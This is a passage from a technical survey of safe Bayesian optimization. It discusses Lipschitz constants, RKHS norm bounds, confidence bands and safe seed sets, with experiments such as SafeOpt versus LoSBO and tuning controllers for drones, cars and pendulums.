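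A better choice of safety function can sometimes remove the jump. The smallest gap between toe and step shrinks gradually as the robot lifts its foot less, so a small gap signals danger before the toe catches, but the designer has to know which contact matters. If the step height varied randomly, the average score would also change gradually with the lift. But f would then be an average, and the robot could still fall in some trials at a setting where f is above the threshold.

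Software can make safety drop suddenly with no physical warning. Suppose a drone's firmware cuts the motors whenever the commanded tilt exceeds 30 degrees. As the controller gains become more aggressive, the largest commanded tilt rises from 27 to 28 to 29 degrees, and the flight score may keep improving until the motors stop. An engineer who knows the rule can exclude gains that would push the tilt past 30 degrees or add the commanded tilt as a safety function. If nobody remembers the rule, a slope limit estimated from the flight scores does not protect against the shutdown.

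### Experiments with constants too high and too low

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of L affects exploration. It used StageOpt, a successor of SafeOpt that first expands the safe set and then optimizes within it. Its version used only the Gaussian process band to classify options as safe, and used L only to identify potential expanders. A wrong L could therefore waste trials but could not cause an unsafe option to be classified as safe.

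On 100 random functions of two inputs, the share of the domain that StageOpt certified within 100 trials depended heavily on L. The team's own method, which does not use L, did at least as well as every version of StageOpt. All of the methods violated safety about equally often.

A second test used the function f(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05 with a threshold of 0, so the function is far above the threshold on the left and approaches it on the right. When L was too low, StageOpt treated almost every option as a potential expander and spent trials on the left, where they were unlikely to enlarge the safe set. When L was too high, it ran out of expanders as soon as the predicted values came near the threshold.

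Even the correct constant would be too restrictive for this function if L were also used to decide which options are safe, as in the original SafeOpt. On a range from −3 to 3, for example, the slope is steepest at the left end, deep inside the safe region, where it is 20. At the right end it is only 0.05. A valid L is therefore 20, which allows steps of only 0.005 at x = 3, where f is about 0.1.

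Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause removed the Lipschitz constant L from SafeOpt in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) because in practice it was one more parameter to tune. They relied on the confidence band alone.

### Safety from the slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues went the other way. They kept L and removed the confidence band from the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), needs a safe seed set, the constant L, and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a trial at xₜ with measurement yₜ, it adds to the safe set every option x with

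yₜ − E − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ h

If a flight at 0.3 returns 0.45, with E = 0.05, L = 2 and h = 0, the true score is at least 0.40, and LoSBO certifies the settings from 0.1 to 0.5. The safety proof takes one line:

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ yₜ − E − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ h

The first inequality uses the slope limit, the second uses the noise limit, and the third is the rule for adding x. The seed set and every later addition are safe, so every trial is safe. The guarantee contains no δ because a violation is impossible if L and E are valid, whatever the measurements turn out to be. The same argument works with a Hölder limit, and with noise limits that differ between options or change over time.

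LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among options it has already certified as safe. The user can therefore change the kernel, the length scale or the scaling factor β during the run without affecting safety.

When E equals the true noise limit, a safe option close to the threshold can still return a measurement below it, and an operator might stop the machine unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid such false alarms. Every newly certified option then clears the threshold by at least the true noise limit, so noise can't push its measurements below the threshold. Doubling E also makes the safe set smaller.

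LoSBO has no exploration guarantee. Its safe set grows only when a single measurement is high enough, so narrowing the band does not by itself enlarge the set, as it can in SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they saw none in their experiments. An invalid band could cause such a failure. If the upper limit at 0.5 wrongly drops below 0.2, LoSBO permanently removes 0.5 from the expanders and may never certify 0.6.

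In their main comparison, Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO and SafeOpt on 100 random functions of one input, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials for each function. They gave SafeOpt a valid band, computed from the correct kernel and the true norm.

| Result | SafeOpt with valid band | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a safety violation | 0% | 0% |
| Runs in which exploration never started | 30.4% | 0.018% |
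| Final performance (0% = threshold, 100% = maximum of f) | 82% | 91% |

The valid bands were so wide that SafeOpt often could not certify any new points as safe. LoSBO could explore with narrower bands (β = 2) because its safety did not depend on β.

The team computed L for both algorithms from the true function, by taking the steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. They also set LoSBO's E to twice the true noise limit. The experiment therefore shows how LoSBO performs when its assumptions hold with a margin. Nobody tested LoSBO with an L that was too low, a case in which it has no second safeguard.

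### LoSBO on a test car

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety functions and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car drove laps of a test track, at about 55 km/h on the straights, and had to stay within 2 metres of its planned line. After a simulated 1-metre sideways disturbance, it also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second.

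The team rescaled each controller parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set the constants from expert knowledge and simulation. For the distance from the line, they chose L = 4 when tuning one parameter and L = 10 when tuning three. A constant of 4 means moving the parameter across its whole range changes the car's largest deviation by at most 4 metres. For the turning rate, they chose 1.5. Since the margin on that limit cannot exceed 0.2, a single lap could certify at most 0.2 / 1.5, or 13 per cent of the range, in either direction.

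Performance improved by 70 per cent in 15 trials with one parameter, and by a further 28 per cent in 13 trials with three. None of the car's trials was unsafe, but this is weak evidence that the constants were valid, because a version of SafeOpt that used a heuristic band also had no violations in the team's simulations. The constant for the turning rate was 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car. If the true constant lies between those values, the guarantee did not cover the drive. Faults in data transmission also corrupted some of the measurements, which makes a noise limit unreliable.

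### Whether engineers can know L

Fiedler and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee should rest only on assumptions its users can interpret. A slope limit qualifies because it bounds how sensitive the outcome is to the settings, and control engineers have long worked with such limits. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, add that the value of the limit can come from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation, though they accept that practitioners have to judge this case by case.

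Tokmak and colleagues reply that both L and the noise limit are unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating a norm. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding an upper limit on L is not trivial.

Both sides have a point, because understanding a constant is different from knowing its value. An engineer can compare "4 metres across the whole range" with experience and say when it looks wrong, but can't do the same with a norm. A norm bound is also the stronger assumption. For the kernel used on the quadrotor, every function with norm at most B is Lipschitz with constant √3·κB/ℓ, so a valid L can be calculated from B, but not the reverse. Tokmak and colleagues use a relation of this kind to replace L in their own algorithm.

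Tokmak and colleagues are closer to the truth about knowing the value, at least for feedback controllers. The system that multiplies its distance by a has one parameter and no unmodelled physics, yet its slope grows by a factor of more than 400 million between a = 0.9 and a = 1.1. Experience with well-behaved settings is a poor guide to such a function. Engineers can explore the steep part without risk in a simulator, but the simulator includes only the contacts and software rules that someone has modelled.

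### Estimating L from data

Trials give lower limits on L. If flights at 0.3 and 0.4 return 0.45 and 0.30, and no error exceeds 0.05, the true scores differ by at least 0.05 over a distance of 0.1, so L is at least 0.5. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) takes the largest such value over all pairs of trials. When the inputs are known exactly, its estimate is

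L̂ = max over all pairs of ( |yⱼ − yₖ| − 2E ) / d(xⱼ, xₖ), or 0 if this is negative

The same two flights give no upper limit, because f could have a narrow dip of any steepness between them. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) states that, in general, one cannot estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input, because L depends on the steepest pair of inputs in the whole domain. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound and proves that it converges to L. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies an estimator that picks the smallest constant consistent with the data. This estimator also converges to the true constant, but until then it underestimates it, which is dangerous for a safe learner.

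Other results concern how much data a good estimate needs. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, proved lower bounds on the number of samples, with and without noise, and proposed a least-squares estimator that converges under general noise. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers n uniformly random samples of a function with p inputs. Under a mild assumption, the probability that no pair of samples gives an estimate within a tolerance τ is at most

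3 · exp(−c · n · τ^(2p−1))

where c depends on p. To halve the tolerance at the same failure probability, this bound requires twice as many samples for one input, 8 times as many for two, and 32 times as many for three.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) compensates for underestimation by rounding the estimated constant up to the next value on a fixed list. After finitely many random evaluations, the rounded value is a valid Lipschitz constant. But the number of evaluations needed depends on the unknown function, so a user cannot tell from the data whether the rounded value is valid yet.

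Other guarantees hold for most pairs of samples. Under the bound in the 2020 paper on model invalidation, 461 random samples are enough to say, with 99 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of further samples from the same source will show a steeper slope. The exceptions could be the pairs on either side of a sudden drop in safety.

A safe learner also cannot sample uniformly at random. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L takes trials, and under a hard safety requirement those trials must already be safe. Safe trials can produce an estimate of L that is far too low. In the multiplying system, a learner that has tried only settings between a = 0.90 and a = 0.92 has seen no slope above 0.026. If it uses that value as L, its margin of 2 lets it certify every setting within 77 of those it has tried, including a = 1.1, where the final distance is 13,781 and the permitted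 distance is 2.

If we also assume that the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, slopes measured at safe settings put an upper limit on the slopes just beyond them. But M is again a maximum over the whole range, so safe trials can show that a chosen M is too small but never that it is large enough.

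## Assuming a function class and a norm bound

Besides the slope limit, SafeOpt needs a valid confidence band, which the usual theorems provide under two assumptions. The first is that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a class of functions the kernel generates. The second is that the norm of f in this space, a measure of how large and rough f is, is at most a number B that the user knows.

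### Functions built from a kernel

If one input of the kernel stays fixed at xᵢ, then k(x, xᵢ) is a function of x alone, a hill centred on xᵢ. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of such hills,

f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + α₂ k(x, x₂) + … + αₙ k(x, xₙ)

and also the functions that such sums approach in the limit. The squared norm of a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The prediction of Gaussian process regression is also such a sum, with one hill for each tried input. Doubling f doubles its norm, so the bound B depends on the units used to measure safety.

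In the earlier example of two invented flights, the gains were one length scale apart and the scores were 1.0 and 1.4. If these scores are exact and κ = 1, the smallest norm of any function in the class that passes through both points is 1.45. If the second score had been −3, the smallest norm would be 4.1. If the gains had also been a tenth of a length scale apart, it would be 24.5. A norm bound therefore limits how much f can change over a short distance. With B = 3, the learner assumes that the drop from 1.0 to −3 cannot happen.

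### The norm as an energy

When the kernel depends only on the difference between its two inputs, one can also write the norm in terms of frequencies. With a single input,

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |F(ω)|² / S(ω) dω

F(ω) is the Fourier transform of f, which measures how strongly f oscillates at frequency ω, and S(ω) is the Fourier transform of the kernel. For a smooth kernel, S(ω) falls towards zero as the frequency rises. Because the norm divides by S(ω), fast oscillations add heavily to it. Fiedler and colleagues describe the norm as a generalised energy that penalises high frequencies.

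Kernels differ in how heavy this penalty is. For the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²), the penalty 1/S grows like exp(l²ω²/2). For the Matérn kernel that the quadrotor used, it grows only like ω⁴, and the norm becomes an integral that one can read directly. With κ = 1 and c = √3/ℓ,

‖f‖² = (1/4c³) ∫ (c⁴ f² + 2c² f′² + f″²) dx

The integral adds up the squared size, slope and curvature of f over the whole line. If f is defined only on part of the line, its norm is the smallest norm of any extension to the whole line.

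### Which functions belong

Take a Gaussian bump of width w, f(x) = exp(−x² / 2w²). Under the squared exponential kernel its squared norm is

‖f‖² = w² / (l √(2w² − l²))

This is finite only if w exceeds l/√2, or about 0.71 length scales. A narrower bump is infinitely differentiable and looks perfectly harmless, but it lies outside the class. The same bumps all belong to the Matérn class:

| Width of bump, in length scales | Norm, squared exponential kernel | Norm, Matérn kernel |
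|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.71 | 2.36 | 1.04 |
| 0.70 | infinite | 1.04 |
| 0.20 | infinite | 3.07 |
| 0.05 | infinite | 22.7 |

The bumps of width 0.71 and 0.70 never differ by more than about 0.01. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes hundreds of flights at a single setting to detect such a difference, yet one function has a modest norm and the other has none. So nobody can check membership in the squared exponential class by experiment. The class also leaves out some very simple functions. On a continuous range it does not even contain the constant f = 0.5, because the norm of a bump grows without limit as the bump gets wider. (Users can deal with this one by putting the constant into the prior mean.)

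The Matérn column shows how a norm bound protects a learner. A dip in safety has the same norm as a bump of the same size and shape. A dip of depth 1 that is 0.05 length scales wide has a norm of 22.7, which exceeds the assumed bound B = 5, so the learner need not search for such dips between its trials.

Kinks lie outside both classes. The squared exponential class contains only infinitely differentiable functions, and at a kink the integral of f″² in the Matérn norm is infinite. Jumps lie outside the RKHS of every continuous kernel. A lemma in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows why:

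|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′)))

The lemma applies to kernels like these, where k(x, x) is constant. As x′ approaches x, the right side goes to zero, so f cannot jump. This excludes the walking robot whose toe catches on the step and the drone whose firmware cuts the motors.

On a finite grid, every function belongs to the class of either kernel, so the assumption can fail only if the function's norm exceeds B. Suppose the robot's score jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 between two neighbouring settings. Under the Matérn kernel, the score function's norm is at least 6.1 if the settings are a tenth of a length scale apart, and at least 58 if they are a hundredth apart. As the grid gets finer, the B required for a jump of this size grows without limit.

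In their short paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe consider membership in the function class harmless in most cases and the known norm bound a severe limitation. Fiedler and colleagues are more careful in their longer paper, where they warn that f can fall outside the class if the length scale is wrong, even when the user has picked the right family of kernels. The table supports this warning for the squared exponential kernel. With a Matérn kernel and a safety function that has no kinks or jumps, membership is a fairly mild assumption.

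### Approximation and random draws

Tokmak and colleagues defend the membership assumption in another way. For many kernels, the RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous f (universal approximation), so even an f outside the RKHS has a close approximation inside it.

The confidence band depends on the norm of the function in the class that approximates f, and this norm can grow without limit as the approximation improves. For example, a small parabola between −ε and ε can round off the kink in |x|. The rounded function is in the Matérn class on any limited range, and it differs from |x| by at most ε/2. Its curvature is 1/ε across the parabola's width of 2ε, so the curvature part of the squared norm is proportional to 1/ε. Once ε is small, making the approximation 100 times more accurate makes the norm about 10 times larger. For the squared exponential kernel, the norm grows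 much faster. A very accurate approximation of f therefore requires a norm bound B so large that the band is useless.

A function drawn at random from a Gaussian process almost never belongs to the RKHS of the same kernel, so trusting the Gaussian process model does not justify assuming that f belongs to the RKHS. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) state the test that shows this in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The test uses the function of smallest RKHS norm that agrees with f on a finite set of inputs. f belongs to the RKHS exactly when the norms of these functions stay below one fixed limit for all finite sets of inputs.

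Let the vector g hold the values of a random draw at n inputs. The smallest squared norm of any function with those values is gᵀK⁻¹g. Since g is Gaussian with covariance K, this squared norm has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so it averages n. The norm of a draw is typically about 7 on a grid of 50 settings and about 50 on a grid of 2,500, and it has no limit on a continuous range. Random draws are rougher than the functions in the class. Algorithms such as SafeSlope assume that f is a random draw, and this assumption therefore neither implies SafeOpt's nor follows from it.

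### From the norm to the confidence band

Given both assumptions, a valid band extends β standard deviations on each side of the prediction, where

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ))

Fiedler and colleagues obtained this formula from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. (A tighter version, which Tokmak and colleagues derive from the same source, has the square root of the determinant in its place.)

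The first term covers the error the regression would make even with perfect measurements. Before any trial, the prediction is 0 and the standard deviation is κ, so this part of the band runs from −Bκ to Bκ, which contains all values of every function with norm at most B. After some trials, f can still differ by up to B standard deviations from the prediction that noise-free measurements would give.

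The second term covers the measurement noise. R measures the spread of the noise in the sub-Gaussian sense, and λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, so R/√λ is 1 when the user sets λ = R². The determinant equals 1 before any trial and grows as the trials provide more information about f. The failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm.

For the two flights, with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the determinant is about 7,865 and the second term is 5.2. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises the second term only to 6.0. But B enters β in full, so an error of 5 in B changes β more than an error in δ by a factor of many thousands.

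With B = 3, the valid β is 8.2. The setting halfway between the two flights had a predicted value of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The learner accepted it because β = 2 gave a lower limit of 0.42. With β = 8.2, the lower limit is −2.2, so the band no longer certifies the setting.

This gap explains why most practitioners still set β to 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues say an algorithm with such a constant may still be usefully cautious, but they also cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which wrong kernel settings led to actual safety violations.

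Looking for a good constant by trial and error can break a hard safety requirement, because the trials that expose a bad constant are already violations. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a method with a tuning phase solves a different problem, and that comparing its performance with that of a method using a valid β would be meaningless.

### Experiments with wrong norms

To see whether an invalid band leads to unsafe trials, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on one random function from the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel. They built it in the same way as the functions in their test of the band, which all had a norm of 10 on a range about 28 length scales wide. They set the safety threshold a fifth of a standard deviation below the function's average value, and they calculated a valid L from the true function. Each experiment consisted of 10,000 runs from random safe starting points,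 with fresh noise each time. Only the scaling factor differed:

| How the team set β | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Formula with an assumed norm of 2.5, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. The wrong norm bound produced 13 times as many, although the kernel, the noise and the slope limit were all as assumed. If the regression assumes the true noise variance, B = 2.5 makes β larger than 5.5 from the start, so the band extends more than 5.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Someone who considers two standard deviations cautious would have thought this band very safe.

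The experiment used a single function, so 28.6 and 13.4 per cent are not general failure rates. In the same team's test of the band alone, the rate varied greatly from function to function. The experiment does show that a wrong norm can cause frequent violations when every other premise holds.

### Why a very large B is no way out

If a user picks a very large B to be cautious, the class includes functions so rough that nearby trials provide almost no information about an untried setting.

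Suppose that the seed setting scores exactly 1.4, the threshold is 0, and the next setting on the grid is 0.3 length scales away. Under the Matérn kernel, the smallest norm of a function that scores 1.4 at the seed and 0 at the next setting is 3.27. If the user picks B = 3.5, the class therefore includes a function that scores 1.4 at the seed and less than 0 at the next setting. Repeating the seed flight can't rule this function out, so a learner that relies on the norm bound alone never leaves the seed. Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility argument applies here even though B is only 2.5 times the smallest norm that fits the seed flight.

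If the slope limit L is valid, repeated flights at the seed can narrow the band there until the neighbour can be certified using L. But the number of flights needed grows with the square of β. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, narrowing the band to 0.2 on each side takes about 16 flights if β is 8 and 225 if β is 30.

In an example from Tokmak and colleagues, the assumed norm is five times the true one. Their algorithm, which uses the norm in place of L, cannot certify any setting, so it runs no trials. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that users don't know what a "very conservative" norm would be in a given application.

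### Where a value for B could come from

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known expressions for the norm to see whether any could be used to derive a value for B from engineering knowledge. Several apply to every kernel, but they require exact values of f and yield only lower bounds when computed. Others, such as the energy formula, give good intuition for what the norm penalises. The team knows of no realistic, non-trivial case where anyone has used them to derive an upper bound.

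With one input, the engineer could use the Matérn integral to calculate a valid B from limits on the value, slope and curvature of f at every setting. The slope limit L is already difficult to justify, and the curvature limit, which bounds how fast the slope changes, is harder. With three inputs, the norm of the same kernel involves third derivatives.

Recent theory mostly still assumes that the norm bound B is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives bands for non-Gaussian noise but keeps this assumption, noting that it is common in the literature. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the norm bound to the difference between the real system and a prior model of it. This can help because a good model leaves a smaller and smoother difference to learn. B then bounds the model's error, and the user must still know it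 in advance.

LoSBO avoids the norm by relying on a slope limit for safety. Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm.

### Estimating the norm from data

As with the slope, data gives a lower limit on the norm, namely the smallest norm that fits the measurements, but no upper limit.

Wenzel and colleagues try to extrapolate from the lower limits. They sample f on finer and finer sets of points, and at each stage calculate the smallest norm that fits. For a function in the class, these norms rise towards the true norm. If f is also somewhat smoother than the class requires, the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable rate, as a power of the spacing between points. The method fits the curve

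smallest squared norm ≈ c₁ − c₂ · (spacing)^b

to the results and takes √c₁ as its estimate of ‖f‖. A second version of the method estimates an upper limit. The theory covers Matérn and similar kernels but leaves out the squared exponential.

Instead of a known B, this requires the extra smoothness and the ability to sample f anywhere, without noise or danger. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler have in mind tasks such as replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation, where f is the slow program's output and an engineer can compute it at a desk. A drone's safety function can't be sampled this way. The learner gets noisy scores from inside the safe set, and the steepest part of f may lie outside it.

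*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) proposed a method for safe learning on real hardware that generates random functions that agree with the trials so far and compares their norms with that of f. Its guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as f. It is hard to say when this holds for a real system. The successor method by Tokmak and colleagues instead assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution.

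In each round, the newer method generates 1,000 random functions, each a weighted sum of at least 500 kernel functions. The algorithm chooses some of the weights so that the sum passes through the measurements, up to noise, and draws the others at random between −1 and 1. It then discards the almost 80 random functions with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A binomial formula determines how many it may discard. If f is one more draw from the same source, its norm is at most B with probability 90 per cent, and this guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence over the random functions.

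The experiments used these settings, which also affect the safety guarantee. With δ = 0.01 for the band, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. This is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99 per cent guarantee when B is known.

The team tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. It was too low for 2 of them, well within the permitted 10 per cent. In a separate example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with the norm bound B set to 1. With B = 25 it was safe but did not find the best setting in the time allowed. The new method stayed safe and found the best setting. It also tuned two controller gains for a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, in 30 trials without a safety violation.

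The artificial functions were weighted sums of random kernel functions, much like the random functions that the algorithm generates. The test therefore shows that the method works when its main assumption nearly holds, but not that a real machine's safety function resembles such sums.

The user still guesses B indirectly, by choosing the number of hills and the range of their weights. Weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 have an average square of 1/3, so a sum of 500 hills has a squared norm of about 500/3 on average before any data constrains it. Its norm is typically about 13. The team notes that its settings allow norms of up to 500, but that would require all the hills to sit in the same place with the largest possible weights. Even a norm of 50 would practically never come up.

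Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that f is in reality a single fixed function, that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, and that generating random functions amounts to imposing a prior on f. They argue that SafeOpt's fixed B also restricts f and cannot adapt to data. This is a fair comparison, since the prior and B are both guesses. But SafeOpt's guarantee holds for every function that meets its norm bound, while the new guarantee holds only on average over functions.

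### Local norms

Like a single slope limit, a single norm bound for the whole range of settings is often too pessimistic, because most of the norm can come from unstable settings that a safe learner never visits.

Tokmak and colleagues therefore draw several boxes of increasing size around each trial and estimate a separate norm inside each box. The norm of f on a box cannot exceed its norm on the whole range, so the bands can be narrower and the learner can explore faster. In each round, the algorithm searches all the boxes and the whole range, and picks the promising setting with the greatest uncertainty.

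Local norms require the assumption about random functions to hold inside each box. The guarantee also applies to only one box at a time, so in a long run that uses many boxes, the chance that all their estimates are high enough can be well below 90 per cent. The boxes that matter most for safety reach past the tested settings towards the boundary, where f may start to change faster than any trial has shown.

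### Sampling whole functions

A user who is willing to generate random functions does not need a norm bound. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a recipe that produces random functions. The algorithm generates many functions that agree with the data and, at each setting, uses their lowest and highest values as the limits of the band. If the true f is another draw from the same recipe, it will probably lie within the band.

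The band's reliability depends on the number of random functions. In an example with 1,000 settings, the goal was for f to lie inside the band everywhere with probability 90 per cent. A standard formula based on the number of settings required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of these touched the edge of the band at any point. A refined method adjusts the requirement according to how many functions touch the edge, and it needed 674 functions for the final band.

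The recipe may include jumps. The team demonstrated this with functions built from Haar wavelets, which are small rectangular steps, and the band contained the discontinuous test function. Neither a norm bound with a continuous kernel nor a slope limit allows such a function on a continuous range. But the user has to put the jumps into the recipe. A user who forgot the firmware rule that cuts the drone's motors would leave out the jump it causes, and the random functions would all be smooth where the real one drops. The team leaves the effect of a wrong recipe to future work.

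The safety guarantee is also weaker than the hard requirement because it covers one trial at a time. In the team's hardware experiment, the algorithm tuned a pendulum in 20 trials, each with a permitted failure probability of 10 per cent, and no trial was unsafe. If failures were independent and as frequent as the guarantee allows, the chance of at least one failure in 20 trials would be 88 per cent. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance that the whole run is safe by adding up the failure probabilities, the user would have to limit each trial's failure probability to 0.05 per cent, which requires many more random functions and gives a wider band.

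### Working with the wrong kernel

Even a correct norm is useless if it is for the wrong kernel. For squared exponential kernels, shortening the length scale l always enlarges the class. For example, the class includes a bump of width 0.5 when l = 0.5 but not when l = 1. The norm of a function already in the class rises only slowly as l shrinks. For a bump of width 1, it rises from 1.0 to 2.7 when l falls from 1 to 0.1. The main drawback is that each trial at l = 0.1 gives information over only a tenth of the distance it would at l = 1.

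A 2019 method by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause uses this fact for optimization with an unknown length scale. It gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound, so that the class eventually contains f. Tokmak and colleagues note that the method gives no safety guarantee and does not indicate when the class is large enough. Until then, every trial relies on a band that may be invalid. Fiedler and colleagues also warn that the method may sample unsafe inputs.

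Another approach accepts that f lies outside the class and limits how far. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) restates a result of this kind by Bogunovic and Krause. The result assumes that f is the sum of a function in the class, with norm at most B, and a remainder whose size never exceeds a known ρ. The band must allow for the remainder at the setting in question, which adds ρ, and for the remainder's effect on all the past measurements, which can shift the prediction by up to ρ√(t/λ) standard deviations after t trials.

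The second effect is large, adding 5.5 to β with ρ = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and 30 trials, even though the remainder is no bigger than the typical measurement error. This is because the remainder can push every measurement in the most harmful direction, whereas noise partly averages out over many trials. The 2026 paper uses the wider band to limit regret, and its result does not concern safety. A safety proof could use the same band, but the user would then need to know both B and ρ. If f has a kink or a jump, a smaller ρ requires a larger B, because the approximation to f must be closer.

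## Assuming a known safe starting point

A slope limit or a norm bound relates untried options to tried ones, so neither is much help before the first trial. At that point, the confidence band certifies a setting only if the threshold lies below −Bκ. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that cannot certify any location at the start, so nothing would restrict its first move. Safe learners therefore begin with a safe seed set S₀, which contains options the user declares safe in advance. Even the method by Tokmak and colleagues that replaces the norm bound with randomly generated functions needs a seed set.

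### What a learner can reach from its seed

The seed set also determines the reachable safe set, everything that a learner could certify step by step from S₀ if it measured f to within ε. Take h = 0, L = 2, ε = 0.02 and these invented scores:

| Setting | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

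A learner that starts at 0.2 can rely on a margin of 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38, so it can certify settings up to 0.38 / 2 = 0.19 away, which adds 0.1 and 0.3. From those it can certify 0.0 and 0.4, whose scores are too low to add anything else. The best score in its reachable set is 0.4, at the seed. It never finds the 0.7 at setting 0.9, because 0.5 is unsafe. A flight certifies every setting within a certain distance, so a flight below 0.5 could certify a setting above 0.5 only by certifying 0.5 too, which cannot happen if the slope limit is valid.

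More flights do not help. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) states formally that SafeOpt can discover the best safe option after n rounds only if it could already do so from the seed.

The seed's score is a poor predictor of where the learner can get to. A learner that starts at 0.7, with a score of 0.3, reaches 0.9, while one that starts at 0.6, with a score of 0.1, never moves. All three seeds are safe, and the safety theorem holds for all three runs.

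Separate safe regions also occur in robotics. Sukhija and colleagues tuned two controller parameters of a simulated robot arm. A grid search, which would have been too risky on the real arm, revealed a second safe region. SafeOpt never found that region in 200 trials and hardly improved on its starting policy, which was already close to the best in the first region.

A rougher safety function makes the reachable set smaller. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* defines reachability with the function's RKHS norm in place of L. Under the Matérn kernel with κ = 1, a function of norm 3 must exceed the threshold by at least 0.49 at the seed before the learner can certify a setting a tenth of a length scale away, and a function of norm 6 must exceed it by at least 0.98.

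### How much different theories require

SafeOpt needs only one safe point to start from, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly requires a set of safe starting states. Relying on a known starting point weakens the guarantee about the result. For example, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) aim only for the best option reachable from the starting point, which is worse when the starting point is poor.

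Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, keep as their target the best action anywhere that clears the threshold by ε. This requires a seed set rich enough to identify the safety function. Their algorithm first tries random actions from the seed set to learn that function, then optimizes over all actions whose lower limits clear the threshold, wherever they are.

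If the safety function is a weighted sum of m known features, m seed actions with linearly independent features are enough. A linear function of d inputs needs d seed actions, and a quadratic function of ten inputs needs 66. For the squared exponential kernel, the number grows like (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ, where T is the number of rounds. With T = 500 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 160 actions for two inputs and 2,600 for three, ignoring constants.

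Such a seed set can get a learner past an unsafe gap. Suppose, for example, that the safety function is known to be quadratic in one setting, and its values at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.24, 0.15 and 0.08. The only quadratic through these points is x² − x + 0.24. It is negative between 0.4 and 0.6 but equals 0.15 at 0.9, so the learner can go straight to 0.9.

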